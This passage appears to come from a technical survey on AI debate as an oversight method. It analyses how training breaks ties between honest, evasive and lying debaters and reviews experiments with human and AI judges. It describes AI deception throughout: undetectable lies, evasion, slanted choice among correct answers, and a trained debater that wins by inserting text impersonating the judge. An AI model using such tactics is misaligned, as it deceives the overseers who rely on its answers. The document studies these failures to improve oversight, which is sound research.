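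Overturning a majority of 66 of the 99 papers would require changing 17 of the supporting marks, which would leave 49. Changing a non-supporting mark would only add to the majority. The sensitivity calculation gives each paper a weight and makes the sum of the weights as small as possible, while requiring any set of changes that would overturn the conclusion to have a total weight of at least 1. The solution gives each of the 66 supporting papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of 0. The sum is 66/17, or about 3.88, so the argument passes if the limit is 4.

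Bob picks papers in proportion to their weights. Each of the 66 has a 1 in 66 chance of being picked, and the other 33 have no chance. If Bob follows the prescribed strategy, he therefore never examines the false marks, however often he repeats the debate. If Alice is honest about everything he examines, she wins every time, just as she would with 80 correct marks.

A different Bob could catch Alice in a one-round debate. If he picks one of the 14 papers, the human judge finds that it does support the claim, and Alice loses. The table gives Bob's chance of catching her in such a debate for several sets of marks.

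| Papers that support the claim | Papers Alice marks as supporting it | Her answer | Prescribed Bob, one debate | Prescribed Bob, 20 debates | Bob who picks only among the others, one debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80, all correctly | Right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | 66, all correctly | Right | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| 80 | 85, five falsely | Right | 6% | 70% | 0% |
| 49 | 66, 17 falsely | Wrong | 26% | 99.7% | 0% |

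The prescribed Bob catches Alice when she exaggerates support but not when she understates it. Against him, she does as well by understating support as by reporting it honestly. Honesty still weakly dominates understatement, because some other Bob would expose the understatement. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees soundness only when Alice's answer is wrong.

Whether the tie holds depends on how designers implement Bob. Li and colleagues prove completeness against any strategy Bob might use, which suggests he may depart from the prescribed probabilities. Training would then reward him for examining the 33 papers whenever Alice understates the evidence. But if a program draws the subclaim automatically, Bob has no choice, and the 14 lies tie with honesty against every opponent the rules allow.

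Designers could lower the sensitivity limit instead. With a limit of 4, Alice has to mark at least 66 papers as supporting the claim. With a limit of 3, she has to mark at least 74, which leaves room for only six false marks. But a limit of 3 would also reject an honest argument for a claim that 70 of the 99 papers support, because that argument's sensitivity is 3.33.

The false marks don't harm a user who reads only the answer, but a user who also reads the argument will believe that 14 sound papers of Alice's choosing are flawed or don't support the claim.

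Holland and colleagues found in September 2026 that even if every statement had to be true, Alice could still choose among winning arguments to serve other goals. Better completeness or soundness would not remove this freedom, because both properties concern only the verdict.

### The utility gap in rational proofs

Azar and Micali introduced rational proofs in 2012. In a rational proof, the verifier pays the prover, and the prover tries to earn as much as possible. The definition requires every strategy that maximises the expected payment to give the right answer, so a wrong answer cannot tie with a right one for the highest expected payment. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) extended the idea to several provers who cooperate.

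A proof that the right answer earns the most doesn't rule out near ties. If the right answer earns only a fraction of a cent more than a default answer, a prover may not bother to work it out. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the utility gap, the least a prover loses by giving a wrong answer. They distinguish losses that stay constant as the question gets longer from those that shrink polynomially or exponentially. For a question of *n* = 100 bits, a loss of 1/*n* is 1% of the budget, while a loss of 1/2^*n* is less than 10⁻³⁰ of it. Every rational proof in their model guarantees at least an exponentially small loss, but requiring a larger one can reduce the range of questions these proofs can settle.

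Azar and Micali originally required a loss for any departure from the prescribed strategy, even one that still led to the right answer. Chen and colleagues consider this too strong and note that even Azar and Micali's own protocol does not satisfy it. Chen and colleagues' version requires a loss only for wrong answers, so a prover can send some incorrect messages and lose little. Alice's 14 false marks would be acceptable under this version but not the original.

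Rational proofs and debates can be compared directly because Chen and colleagues show how to replace variable payments with a payment of either 0 or 1. The expected payment then equals the probability that the verifier accepts, so the utility gap is a difference in the probability of winning. By this measure, Li and colleagues' protocol already has a utility gap for wrong answers, because a right answer can always win and a wrong one loses to the prescribed Bob with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

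Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better without more human judgements, for arguments whose sensitivity is at least ρ at every level. They assume that the judge can only consult human judgement and not analyse how it works. For any judge who consults it at most *m* times, there is a case in which the claim is false, but an Alice who argues exactly as if it were true has a win probability at most *m*/ρ^*d* lower than if the claim were true. With ρ = 4 and three levels (*d* = 3), one human judgement lowers her win probability in such a case by at most 1/64. Lowering it by ½ would take at least 32 judgements.

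A definition of a utility gap that covers all dishonesty, not just wrong answers, must first specify which Bob Alice faces. Requiring dishonest Alice to do worse than honest Alice against every Bob is unreasonable, because a careless Bob may let both honest and dishonest arguments win. Requiring it only against the prescribed Bob doesn't work either, because he never catches the 14 false marks. A workable requirement is that, against some optimal Bob, every dishonest Alice wins less often than an honest one by at least a margin δ. The strict complementarity theorem for matrix games guarantees that such a Bob exists, with some positive δ, in any finite debate where no optimal mixture for Alice includes a dishonest plan. It doesn't guarantee that δ is large enough to matter.

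In the example with 99 papers, Bob could penalize every false mark by picking each paper with equal probability. He would then catch any single false mark with probability 1/99, including one that understates the evidence. But his chance of catching the false majority in the last row of the table would fall from 26% to 17%. With three levels of 99 subclaims each, a single false mark at the lowest level would reduce Alice's chance of winning by only about one in a million. Penalizing every false mark thus brings back the exhaustive search that the protocol avoids by concentrating on errors that could change the answer.

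Evasion and slanted selection are even harder to penalise. They involve no false marks, so Bob cannot expose them by picking a different subclaim. The judge would have to recognise that an argument was misleading once Bob pointed it out, and count this against Alice even though her answer was right. The gap would also have to hold for a debater in a lost position, so that conceding honestly earned at least δ more than objecting falsely.

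## Which tied strategy training selects, according to learning theory

When an honest and a dishonest strategy earn the same payoff, which one a debater ends up using depends on the starting model, the training algorithm, small biases in the judge, and anything else the designers reward.

The game of Honest, Evasive and Lie is small enough to work out these effects exactly. Honesty ties with evasion and beats lying by 0.6, while lying beats evasion by 0.2. The optimal strategies are the mixtures that never lie and evade at most 75% of the time. Real debaters don't choose among three labelled strategies, so the percentages below matter less than how they change with the training method.

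### Evasion survives because lies die out

Replicator dynamics is a simple model of learning, taken from evolutionary game theory, in which each strategy's share of play grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a special case of a broad family of algorithms that favour whichever strategies have earned the most so far.

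Suppose a debater trains against copies of itself, and let *h*, *e* and *l* be the shares of honesty, evasion and lying. The average payoff is always 0, because one copy's win is another's loss. The growth rates are therefore:

- honesty: 0.6*l*
- evasion: −0.2*l*
- lying: 0.2*e* − 0.6*h*

The pressure against evasion is proportional to the share of lies. As lies disappear, so does the only disadvantage of evading.

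A debater that starts by using each of the three strategies equally often ends up evading in about a quarter of its debates. Honesty grows three times as fast as evasion shrinks, so the product *h* × *e*³ stays constant at its starting value of (1/3)⁴ = 1/81. Lying loses on average from the start and its share falls towards 0, which leaves *h* = 1 − *e*. The final share of evasion therefore satisfies (1 − *e*)*e*³ = 1/81, and the solution below the starting share is *e* ≈ 0.25.

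A debater that rarely lies at the start keeps more of its evasion. If it starts with 47.5% honesty, 47.5% evasion and 5% lies, the product is 0.475⁴ ≈ 0.051, and training removes the lies but reduces evasion only to about 45%.

Starting with more evasion can even leave less of it at the end. If the debater begins with 5% honesty, 90% evasion and 5% lies, lying does well at first because it beats evasion, the most common strategy. Lies rise to 23% of play before honesty drives them back down, and this temporary rise reduces evasion to 39%.

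According to *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025), play in two-player zero-sum games usually eliminates dominated strategies and then orbits endlessly among the remaining ones. Here the remaining strategies, honesty and evasion, each score zero against the other, so play settles at a point that depends on where it started instead of orbiting.

When two strategies are exact duplicates, such as honesty and a subtle lie that the judge cannot detect, their growth rates are always equal, so training keeps the ratio between them where it started. A model that begins by telling the subtle lie twice as often as the truth will still do so after any amount of training.

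### A penalty selects the tied strategy closest to the reference policy

Developers often train language models with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model that training started from. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a strategy uses option *i* with probability *x*ᵢ and the reference policy uses it with probability *ρ*ᵢ, the divergence KL(*x*, *ρ*) is the sum of *x*ᵢ ln(*x*ᵢ/*ρ*ᵢ) over all options. It is 0 if the strategy and the reference policy are identical. With this penalty, each debater maximises its payoff minus *α* × KL(*x*, *ρ*), where *α* sets the size of the penalty.

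Perolat and colleagues show that the penalised game has only one equilibrium, which depends on the reference policy and on *α*. As *α* shrinks to 0, the equilibrium approaches the optimal strategy with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof is short for a game that treats both debaters alike, provided the reference policy gives every strategy nonzero probability. Let *x* be the strategy that both debaters use in the penalised equilibrium.

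1. Both debaters average 0, since they use the same strategy. If one of them switched to any optimal strategy *x*\* of the original game, it would earn at least 0. Switching cannot be an improvement in equilibrium, so *x*\* must carry at least as large a penalty. Therefore KL(*x*, *ρ*) ≤ KL(*x*\*, *ρ*).
2. If a debater switched to any other strategy *z*, the extra payoff could not exceed the extra penalty. So *z* earns at most *α* × KL(*z*, *ρ*) against *x*. This limit goes to 0 with *α*, so *x* approaches a strategy against which nothing earns more than 0, which makes it optimal.
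3. By the first step, no optimal strategy is closer to the reference policy than this limit. Only one optimal strategy can be the closest, because the optimal strategies form a convex set and KL divergence is strictly convex.

If the reference policy uses honesty, evasion and lying equally often, the closest optimal strategy is an even mixture of honesty and evasion. More generally, the limit has the same ratio of honesty to evasion as the reference policy, except that evasion is capped at 75%.

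How much a uniform reference policy favors evasion depends on how we count strategies. If there is one way to be candid and nine ways to be evasive, a uniform policy chooses evasion nine times as often as candor, and the limit is then 75% evasion.

In practice the penalty stays above 0, which preserves some lying. With a uniform reference policy and *α* = 0.1, play settles at 55% honesty, 41% evasion and 4% lying. With *α* = 0.05, it settles at 52%, 47% and 1%. Evasion increases as the penalty shrinks because fewer lies remain to put it at a disadvantage.

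### What convergence theorems assume about ties

Many proofs that learning algorithms reach an equilibrium assume that there is only one. For older algorithms, the guarantee covers only the average over all of training. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, explain that the average payoff approaches the value of the game, and that the average strategies approach the optimal solution if it is unique. The current strategies may meanwhile cycle or diverge, which is a problem for neural networks because developers deploy the final model and usually cannot average large networks.

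Daskalakis and Panageas study a variant called optimistic multiplicative weights, which adjusts each strategy's probability according to a forecast of its next payoff. They prove that the current strategies converge if the solution is unique and the steps are small enough. They defend the uniqueness assumption by noting that games with several solutions have measure zero among all zero-sum games. But debates produce repeated payoffs and duplicate plans, so they are not typical zero-sum games.

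Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, prove that this algorithm converges exponentially fast, again assuming the equilibrium is unique. They call uniqueness critical to their analysis and leave open whether the algorithm needs it. They also prove that a second algorithm, optimistic gradient descent ascent, converges exponentially fast even when the equilibrium isn't unique. But that theorem measures distance to the nearest equilibrium, so in the three-strategy game a debater that evades 75% of the time and one that is always honest are both at distance 0.

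Their main experiment could not show how the algorithms behave when strategies tie, because it used a random 32 × 32 payoff matrix, which has a unique equilibrium with probability 1.

Dropping the uniqueness assumption matters most when we care which equilibrium training reaches. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) also avoids the assumption and calls this crucial for equilibrium refinements. But proving that play converges is only the first step towards a refinement, because one must still determine which equilibrium it converges to.

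It is clearer which strategy penalised training selects, because the penalty makes the equilibrium unique. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) prove exponential convergence to the penalised equilibrium for any positive penalty. The result holds whether or not the reference policy, which they call a "magnet", is uniform. The guaranteed convergence slows as the penalty shrinks. At the largest step size the theorem allows, it becomes about a hundred times slower when the penalty is reduced tenfold.

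Perolat and colleagues also propose a way to reach an exact equilibrium without shrinking the penalty. They solve the penalised game, use the solution as the next reference policy, and repeat. They prove that this converges if every equilibrium uses all the strategies, and conjecture that it also converges when some equilibria don't. Convergence is only conjectured for the three-strategy game, because none of its equilibria includes lying.

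We can work out where each method goes in this game if it starts from equal thirds, using small steps for the first two:

| Training method | Final share of evasion |
|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics | 25% |
| Gradient ascent on the probabilities | 37% |
| Penalty of 0.1, with each solution as the next reference policy | 42% |
| Penalty shrinking to 0, with a fixed uniform reference policy | 50% |

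All four results are optimal strategies, so a researcher who measured only how much an opponent could exploit them would score them all as perfect. The differences between them come entirely from the algorithms. In a real training run, a choice engineers made for speed or stability could therefore double the amount of evasion.

Recent work is mostly about the speed of convergence. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports a 2024 result that optimistic multiplicative weights eventually converges but can take arbitrarily long. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) is about the same problem. If training stops long before convergence, the tie among optimal strategies may matter less than the strategies training passes through on the way to them.

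### A slightly biased judge, or a small cost of effort

Any bias in the judge breaks the tie. If the judge favours honesty, complete honesty is the only equilibrium. If evasion instead beats honesty by a margin *b*, the only equilibrium mixes honesty, evasion and lying in the proportions 0.2 : 0.6 : *b*, because every strategy earns exactly 0 against this mix. When *b* is small, the mix is close to 75% evasion.

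Honest argument may also take more effort. Suppose it lowers a debater's reward by *c*, for instance because candid answers are longer and training slightly penalizes length. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because the opponent doesn't gain the *c* that the honest debater loses. Giving each debater *c* whenever its opponent is honest makes the game zero-sum again, and it doesn't change either debater's best reply because neither controls what its opponent does. Evasion now beats honesty by *c*, and honesty's margin over lying falls to 0.6 − *c*.

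The equilibrium proportions of honesty, evasion and lying become 0.2 : (0.6 − *c*) : *c*. If *c* is 0.01, equivalent to half a percentage point in win rate, the debater is honest 25% of the time, evades 73.75% and lies 1.25%. The penalty has nearly the same effect as a judge who prefers evasion by 0.01.

Training may not settle at these proportions. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) explains that replicator dynamics circles an equilibrium that uses every strategy, staying at a constant KL divergence from it. With a judge bias of 0.01 and the three strategies starting at equal shares, evasion falls to 27% of play, climbs to 98%, and then declines as lying rises to 42%. The average over a full cycle still equals the equilibrium mixture.

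A real training run would probably not complete the cycle. Between waves, the share of lies falls below one in 10¹⁹, so no debater would ever try one. Evasion would then keep spreading, with nothing to stop it. Designers who saw no lies for thousands of debates might conclude that training had worked, though the first liar to appear would beat the evaders 60% of the time.

If training runs for long enough, the direction of a small bias therefore matters more than its size. Over a short run the size matters too, because without lies the ratio of evasion to honesty grows at a rate of only *b*. With *b* = 0.01, evasion would take about 220 units of time to rise from 25% to 75%, where one unit is the time in which honesty's share grows by a factor of about 1.8 against opponents who always lie.

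### Debates with too many strategies to list

The algorithms above adjust the probability of every strategy separately, which is impossible in a real debate. In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) put the number of strategies at perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰. He was presenting joint work that *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes in full. In their approach, an AI system suggests good replies so that the algorithm never has to list every strategy.

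With exact best replies, the algorithm could still take time comparable to the size of the game. If the AI system instead gives approximately best replies with some randomness, the time depends on the logarithm of the number of strategies, which is roughly 1,000 when there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Hazan said at the time that the algorithm was not yet practical.

The method minimises regret, which is how much better a player could have done with hindsight. When both debaters have low regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium, but low regret does not make that equilibrium any more likely to be honest. Two debaters who always tell the same undetectable lie have no regret, because neither would have won more often by telling the truth. Better algorithms for large games make equilibrium play easier to reach, but they do not break the tie between honest and dishonest strategies.

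### Debaters who must learn what the judge accepts

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. In the settings discussed so far, the payoffs were fixed and the debaters only had to find a good strategy. In each round of the paper's setup, one debater (the Proposer) answers a question and argues for its answer, and the other (the Responder) argues against it. Both then learn the verdict, but they aren't told whether the answer was true.

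Lechner and colleagues first ask what the Responder should try to achieve. If the aim is to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case, every Responder strategy is optimal, because in that case the Proposer always gives the right answer with an irrefutable argument and the Responder loses every round whatever it says. Strategies tie in the same way in a single lost position, but here the tie extends over the whole course of training.

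The tie can be disastrous. In their example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in all *T* rounds, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. One leads the judge to the true answer whatever the Responder says, and the other lets the Responder's reply determine the verdict. The Proposer doesn't know which is which. It starts with a random answer and a random argument, keeps them while it wins, and tries another combination after each loss.

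Suppose the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, which does as well in the worst case as any other strategy. A quarter of the time, the Proposer starts with the false answer and the indecisive argument. The Responder agrees, the judge accepts the false answer, and the Proposer never changes it. The expected number of false answers is therefore at least *T*/4. If the Responder always objects, the Proposer tries 1.5 wrong combinations on average before it finds the decisive argument, and it gives the true answer from then on.

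Lechner and colleagues propose excluding the agreeable Responder by counting only the losses it could have avoided. They prove that the number of false answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, so debaters with low regret must usually be right.

The example is evidence against the worst-case standard, but it is a weaker guide to what training would do. The agreeable Responder repeatedly loses rounds it could have won by objecting, and an algorithm that learns from actual wins and losses would soon detect this. The new standard also keeps one familiar tie. If the Proposer's argument is irrefutable, neither conceding nor lying adds to the Responder's regret. The Responder that always objects has no regret, even though it disputes true answers as readily as false ones.

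In a second example, the Proposer's answers can also tie on worst-case regret. Some questions are so hard to argue that even the best Proposer may lose half its rounds in the worst case. A Proposer that guesses at random on a different, easy question also loses only half its rounds, so its worst-case regret is no higher. It may therefore give *T*/2 wrong answers to a question whose answer it could have learned from the first verdict. Debaters who cooperated to find the truth would make at most one mistake on that question.

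Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperative training deserves more attention. But their cooperative debaters share the goal of making few mistakes, and a designer who cannot observe mistakes cannot reward that goal directly. The result shows how much debaters could learn from a judge if they were willing to cooperate, but not how to give them an incentive to do so.

Errors by the judge make learning harder still. For any number *d*, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem on which cooperative debaters can make as few as *d* mistakes if the judge is reliable. If *k* verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* × *d*. In another example, debaters with a reliable judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they train. If the judge errs in a random third of rounds, always in favour of the false answer, the verdicts carry no more information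 than coin flips, and the debaters are wrong half the time.

### Paying a small bonus for honesty

Training will break ties in some way, so designers could try to break them in favour of honesty. The simplest proposal is to give debaters a slight preference for honesty. Economists, notably Dutta and Sen (2012), have studied people with such a preference. Dutta and Sen call a person partially honest if they tell the truth unless lying would bring a better result.

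In the three-strategy game, a bonus for honest play has the opposite effect of an effort cost. If nothing offsets it, any bonus makes complete honesty the only equilibrium. If the judge prefers evasion by *b* and honesty has an effort cost of *c*, the bonus must exceed *b* + *c* to have this effect.

The designer also has to recognise honesty. Suppose a detector classifies honest play as honest with probability *t*, and evasive play as honest with probability *f*. A bonus of *δ* for play classified as honest gives honesty an average advantage of *δ*(*t* − *f*). For example, if *t* is 90%, *f* is 60% and the bonus is 0.05, the advantage is 0.015, which is too small to overcome a bias and an effort cost that add up to 0.02. Doubling the bonus would be enough, at least until the debaters learned to evade in ways that fooled the detector more often. If *f* rose above *t*, the bonus would favour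 evasion, and a larger bonus would favour it more.

To catch a subtle lie, the detector needs information that the judge doesn't have, because a bonus based on the judge's impression of honesty has no effect on a lie that the judge cannot distinguish from the truth. The detector might examine the model's internals, or compare the model's claims with its answers when it has no reason to mislead.

A debater in a lost position needs a larger incentive to concede, because conceding gives up any chance of winning. If its lies succeed 5% of the time, lying is worth 0.1 more than conceding, so the bonus for an honest concession must exceed 0.1. Demski's rule of taking two points from a debater for each refuted argument serves the same purpose by penalizing failed lies. With either method, the designer has to know roughly how often lies succeed.

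A preference for honest conduct also differs from a preference for reaching the truth. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two debaters who want to hold true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each debater's utility is *wv* − *d*, where *v* is the number of true beliefs it ends up with, *d* is the number of times it changed its mind about a proposition, and *w* is the weight it places on truth. The debaters take turns presenting arguments, each of which rules out some combinations of beliefs.

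Handfield and colleagues find that a higher *w* sometimes produces equilibria in which the two debaters together have less accurate beliefs, contrary to what one might expect. Both benefit when someone explores the alternatives, but each would prefer the other to do the work.

These debaters aren't competing for a judge's verdict, so the result doesn't transfer directly to AI debate. But it suggests caution about giving both debaters a bonus whenever the judge reaches the truth, since one could then get the bonus through the other's work. A bonus for a debater's own honesty avoids this problem because one debater can't earn it for the other.

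### Starting from an honest reference policy

Training with an honest reference policy doesn't require a detector in every debate. By the result on KL divergence, a small penalty preserves the reference policy's ratio of honesty to evasion but doesn't improve it. If the reference policy is honest 94% of the time, evades 5% and lies 1%, the trained policy still evades about 5% of the time as the penalty approaches zero.

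Penalised training is also one of the few methods that can deal with exact duplicates. If the reference policy tells the truth 99 times for every subtle lie, training keeps that ratio, because the game gives neither strategy an advantage.

The size of the penalty is hard to choose when the judge is biased. The table uses the same reference policy and a judge who favours evasion by 0.01.

| Penalty *α* | Share of evasion |
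|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 74% |

The reference policy still has a strong influence when the penalty equals the bias, but almost none when the penalty is a tenth of the bias. A larger penalty is safer in this respect, but it also limits how far the debater can improve on the reference policy's arguments. Designers have to assume that the reference policy is honest on the training questions, which may be much harder than the ones they tested it on. They also need to estimate the judge's bias to know whether the penalty is large enough.

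### Keeping liars in training

Evasion survives in the three-strategy game because the liars disappear, so designers could remove it by continuing to supply liars. If 5% of a debater's opponents always lie, however good the debater becomes, honesty keeps an average advantage over evasion of 0.8 × 5% = 0.04, and evasion shrinks towards 0. The debater that previously retained 45% evasion would fall to 1% after about 110 units of time. If only 1% of opponents were liars, this would take five times as long.

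If the judge also favours evasion by 0.01, evasion spreads unless the liars make up more than 1.2% of opponents. Below that share, the judge's bias outweighs the liars' effect.

The planted liars must tell lies that honest debaters expose and evasive debaters miss, so designers must know that the planted claims are false. Opponents with other faults could teach the debater to evade. For example, evasion earned 0.2 more than honesty against a nitpicker who attacks the wording of specific claims, and the debater learns to evade if the training population contains more than four nitpickers for each liar. Planted liars also cannot help against a subtle lie that beats both honest and evasive opponents.

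### Choices among correct answers

The remaining ties are between answers that would all pass inspection. Tasks such as coding and research advice often have many correct solutions, and even if the reward ensures honesty, a misaligned system could choose among those solutions to serve its own purposes. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, calls this the exploitable search problem and proposes adding another zero-sum game in which, at equilibrium, the system does not exploit its freedom to choose.

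A pattern over many tasks can reveal a bias that no individual debate would. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts, and 10 of every 100 acceptable drafts favour a particular company. Picking one such draft is not suspicious. But a system that chose at random would pick such a draft in about 2 of 20 tasks, and the chance that it would do so in all 20 is one in 10²⁰.

To use this kind of evidence, designers need to know which feature of the drafts to count and roughly what the pattern of choices would look like without exploitation. There might be no pattern to find if the system spread its favouritism across many features or showed it only in the one contract that mattered. Researchers could test the proposal by taking a model deliberately trained to write code with security flaws and measuring whether playing the game made the flaws less common.

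## What experiments with human and AI debaters can show about ties

An experiment shows a tie on a question when the best dishonest strategy wins as often as the honest one against strong opponents. But researchers usually report how often the honest side wins, or how often the judge picks the right answer, averaged over all the questions.

Dishonest debaters could average a 20% win rate against skilled honest ones in several ways. If they win 20% of the time on every question, lying is a losing strategy everywhere, since an honest debater in their place would win half the time. If they win 50% of the time on two-fifths of the questions and never on the rest, lying is optimal on those two-fifths. If they win every debate on one-fifth of the questions and none on the rest, lying is better than honesty on that fifth.

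With one debate per question, these patterns look identical, however many questions the researchers use. With two independently judged debates per question, the dishonest debater wins both on 4% of questions in the first pattern, 10% in the second and 20% in the third. Identifying which questions are tied takes more debates. With 20 debates per question, a researcher who flags every question on which the dishonest debater wins at least seven would catch 94% of the ties, but would also flag 9% of the questions on which the dishonest debater's true win rate is 20%.

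### Digits, where nearly every contest has a winner

In the 2018 digit game, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater the true digit and the other a false one. They didn't train the debaters, but used a search program that chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations. The judge always gave the win to the digit it rated more likely of the two. When the game used six pixels and the liar had to name the false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, averaged over the two speaking orders.

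This design leaves little room for ties, because under perfect play each image has a definite winner for each speaking order. Irving and colleagues also argue that the second speaker can use any winning plan the first speaker has. If we treat the search as perfect play, the win rates for the two orders sort the images into three groups:

| Game | Truth wins in both orders | Whoever speaks second wins | A lie wins in both orders |
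|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, liar commits in advance | 83.8% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| 6 pixels, liar commits in advance | 87.4% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| 4 pixels, no commitment | 51.0% | 17.4% | 31.6% |
| 6 pixels, no commitment | 67.4% | 14.1% | 18.5% |

Honest and dishonest play tie on the images in the middle column if the designer randomises the speaking order. Those images make up only about 3% of the total in the six-pixel game with commitment. Most of the liar's wins came from images where lying was the better strategy in either order.

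The successful lies were also concentrated on particular digits. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. If black pixels had been allowed, an honest debater could have proved that a digit was not an 8 by revealing one where an 8 would be white. The ban on black pixels alone therefore made some of these questions unwinnable for the honest side.

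### Debates about hidden stories

Later experiments used language. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the research, describes stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words and debaters who could show the judge verified quotations. A judge who guessed would be right half the time. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong.

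Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) add that many errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. This is evidence that evasion can mislead a judge, but those consultants had no opponent to point it out.

The skill of the debaters mattered too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 study found debate effective with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. A lie that ties against a weak opponent may therefore lose to a strong one.

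*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues hid the source text from the judge and found that judges did better when the researchers optimised the AI debaters for persuasiveness. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. They also tested a variant in which debaters chose their own side, which matters for ties because a debater forced to lie cannot show which answer it would have preferred.

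Also in 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate by self-play and found that judges became more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). An earlier attempt, which Radhakrishnan (2023) describes in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had produced no significant improvement. In self-play, each of a model's two copies wins half the debates whatever the judge does, so only the win rate of the copy with the true answer is informative. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each copy the wrong answer half the time. Their result suggests that honest debaters' average advantage grew as both sides improved, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors came from tied questions.

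Experiments can make honesty look stronger than it is when the dishonest debaters have not been trained to lie. A model told to defend a claim it disbelieves may lose because it argues poorly, an effect that *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports in its title. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, an AI verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that another AI system was told to defend. The result might have been different if the second system had been trained to defend wrong answers.

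### An average of 50% without an undecided judge

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair. They assigned the sides, did no training, and presented each debate with the arguments in both orders. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

In the main debate condition, human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time (53 of 92 verdicts) afterwards. This improvement was statistically significant, but a tie depends on the final win rate. Coin flips would produce at least 53 correct verdicts about 9% of the time, so these verdicts alone cannot rule out an average tie between truth and falsehood. The experiment also averaged less than one judge per question, far too few to estimate a win rate for any particular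 question.

More confident judges were right more often. In a larger pool of human judges who had read a debate, 61.3% chose the true statement. The share was 75% among the 27.6% of judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and about 56% among the rest. Perhaps this gap arose because some questions were close to ties, or because some judges were close to guessing on every question.

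The results from AI judges show more clearly how an average can mislead. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. After the debates, judges with true beliefs chose the true statement 93.4% of the time, and those with false beliefs chose it 8.1% of the time. The average across both groups was 50.75%, which makes the judges look indifferent. Before the debates, the two groups had chosen the true statement 91.4% and 13.1% of the time, so debate moved both further towards the beliefs they started with.

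This may still have been a tie for the debaters, because they did not know what the judge believed and, with equal numbers of both kinds of judge, either statement won about half the time. A debater who could tell which kind of judge it faced would no longer be indifferent, because it would usually do best to argue for what that judge already believed. Training against one judge gives debaters this kind of information.

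The result also varied with the judging model. When the judges were not told to hold particular beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. A lie that does as well as the truth with one judge may therefore lose with another.

This experiment could not test evasion, because its rules prohibited the most obvious form. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently for its assigned position. They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and drift towards a shared position. This rule sensibly kept two sides in the debate, but it also excluded the hedged answers that might have tied with candid ones.

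### Training both debaters to win

Kenton and colleagues studied a game closer to the one that theorists describe. They trained one Gemini model to play both debaters on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice solves the problem and can give any answer she likes. Bob then criticises her solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words. A weaker Gemini model, which stays fixed during training, votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder.

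They compared this with training Alice without Bob, and with rewarding her directly for matching the correct answer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with direct rewards. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy then declined while her reward kept rising. She had learned to win votes by other means, such as inserting text that impersonated the judge. This text eventually appeared in almost every solution. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

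On problems that Alice could solve, wrong answers probably seldom earned as much as right ones. She got 22.7% of answers wrong even when the reward depended directly on correctness, and her accuracy in the debate game differed by only 2.6 percentage points, so most of her errors in the game were probably honest mistakes.

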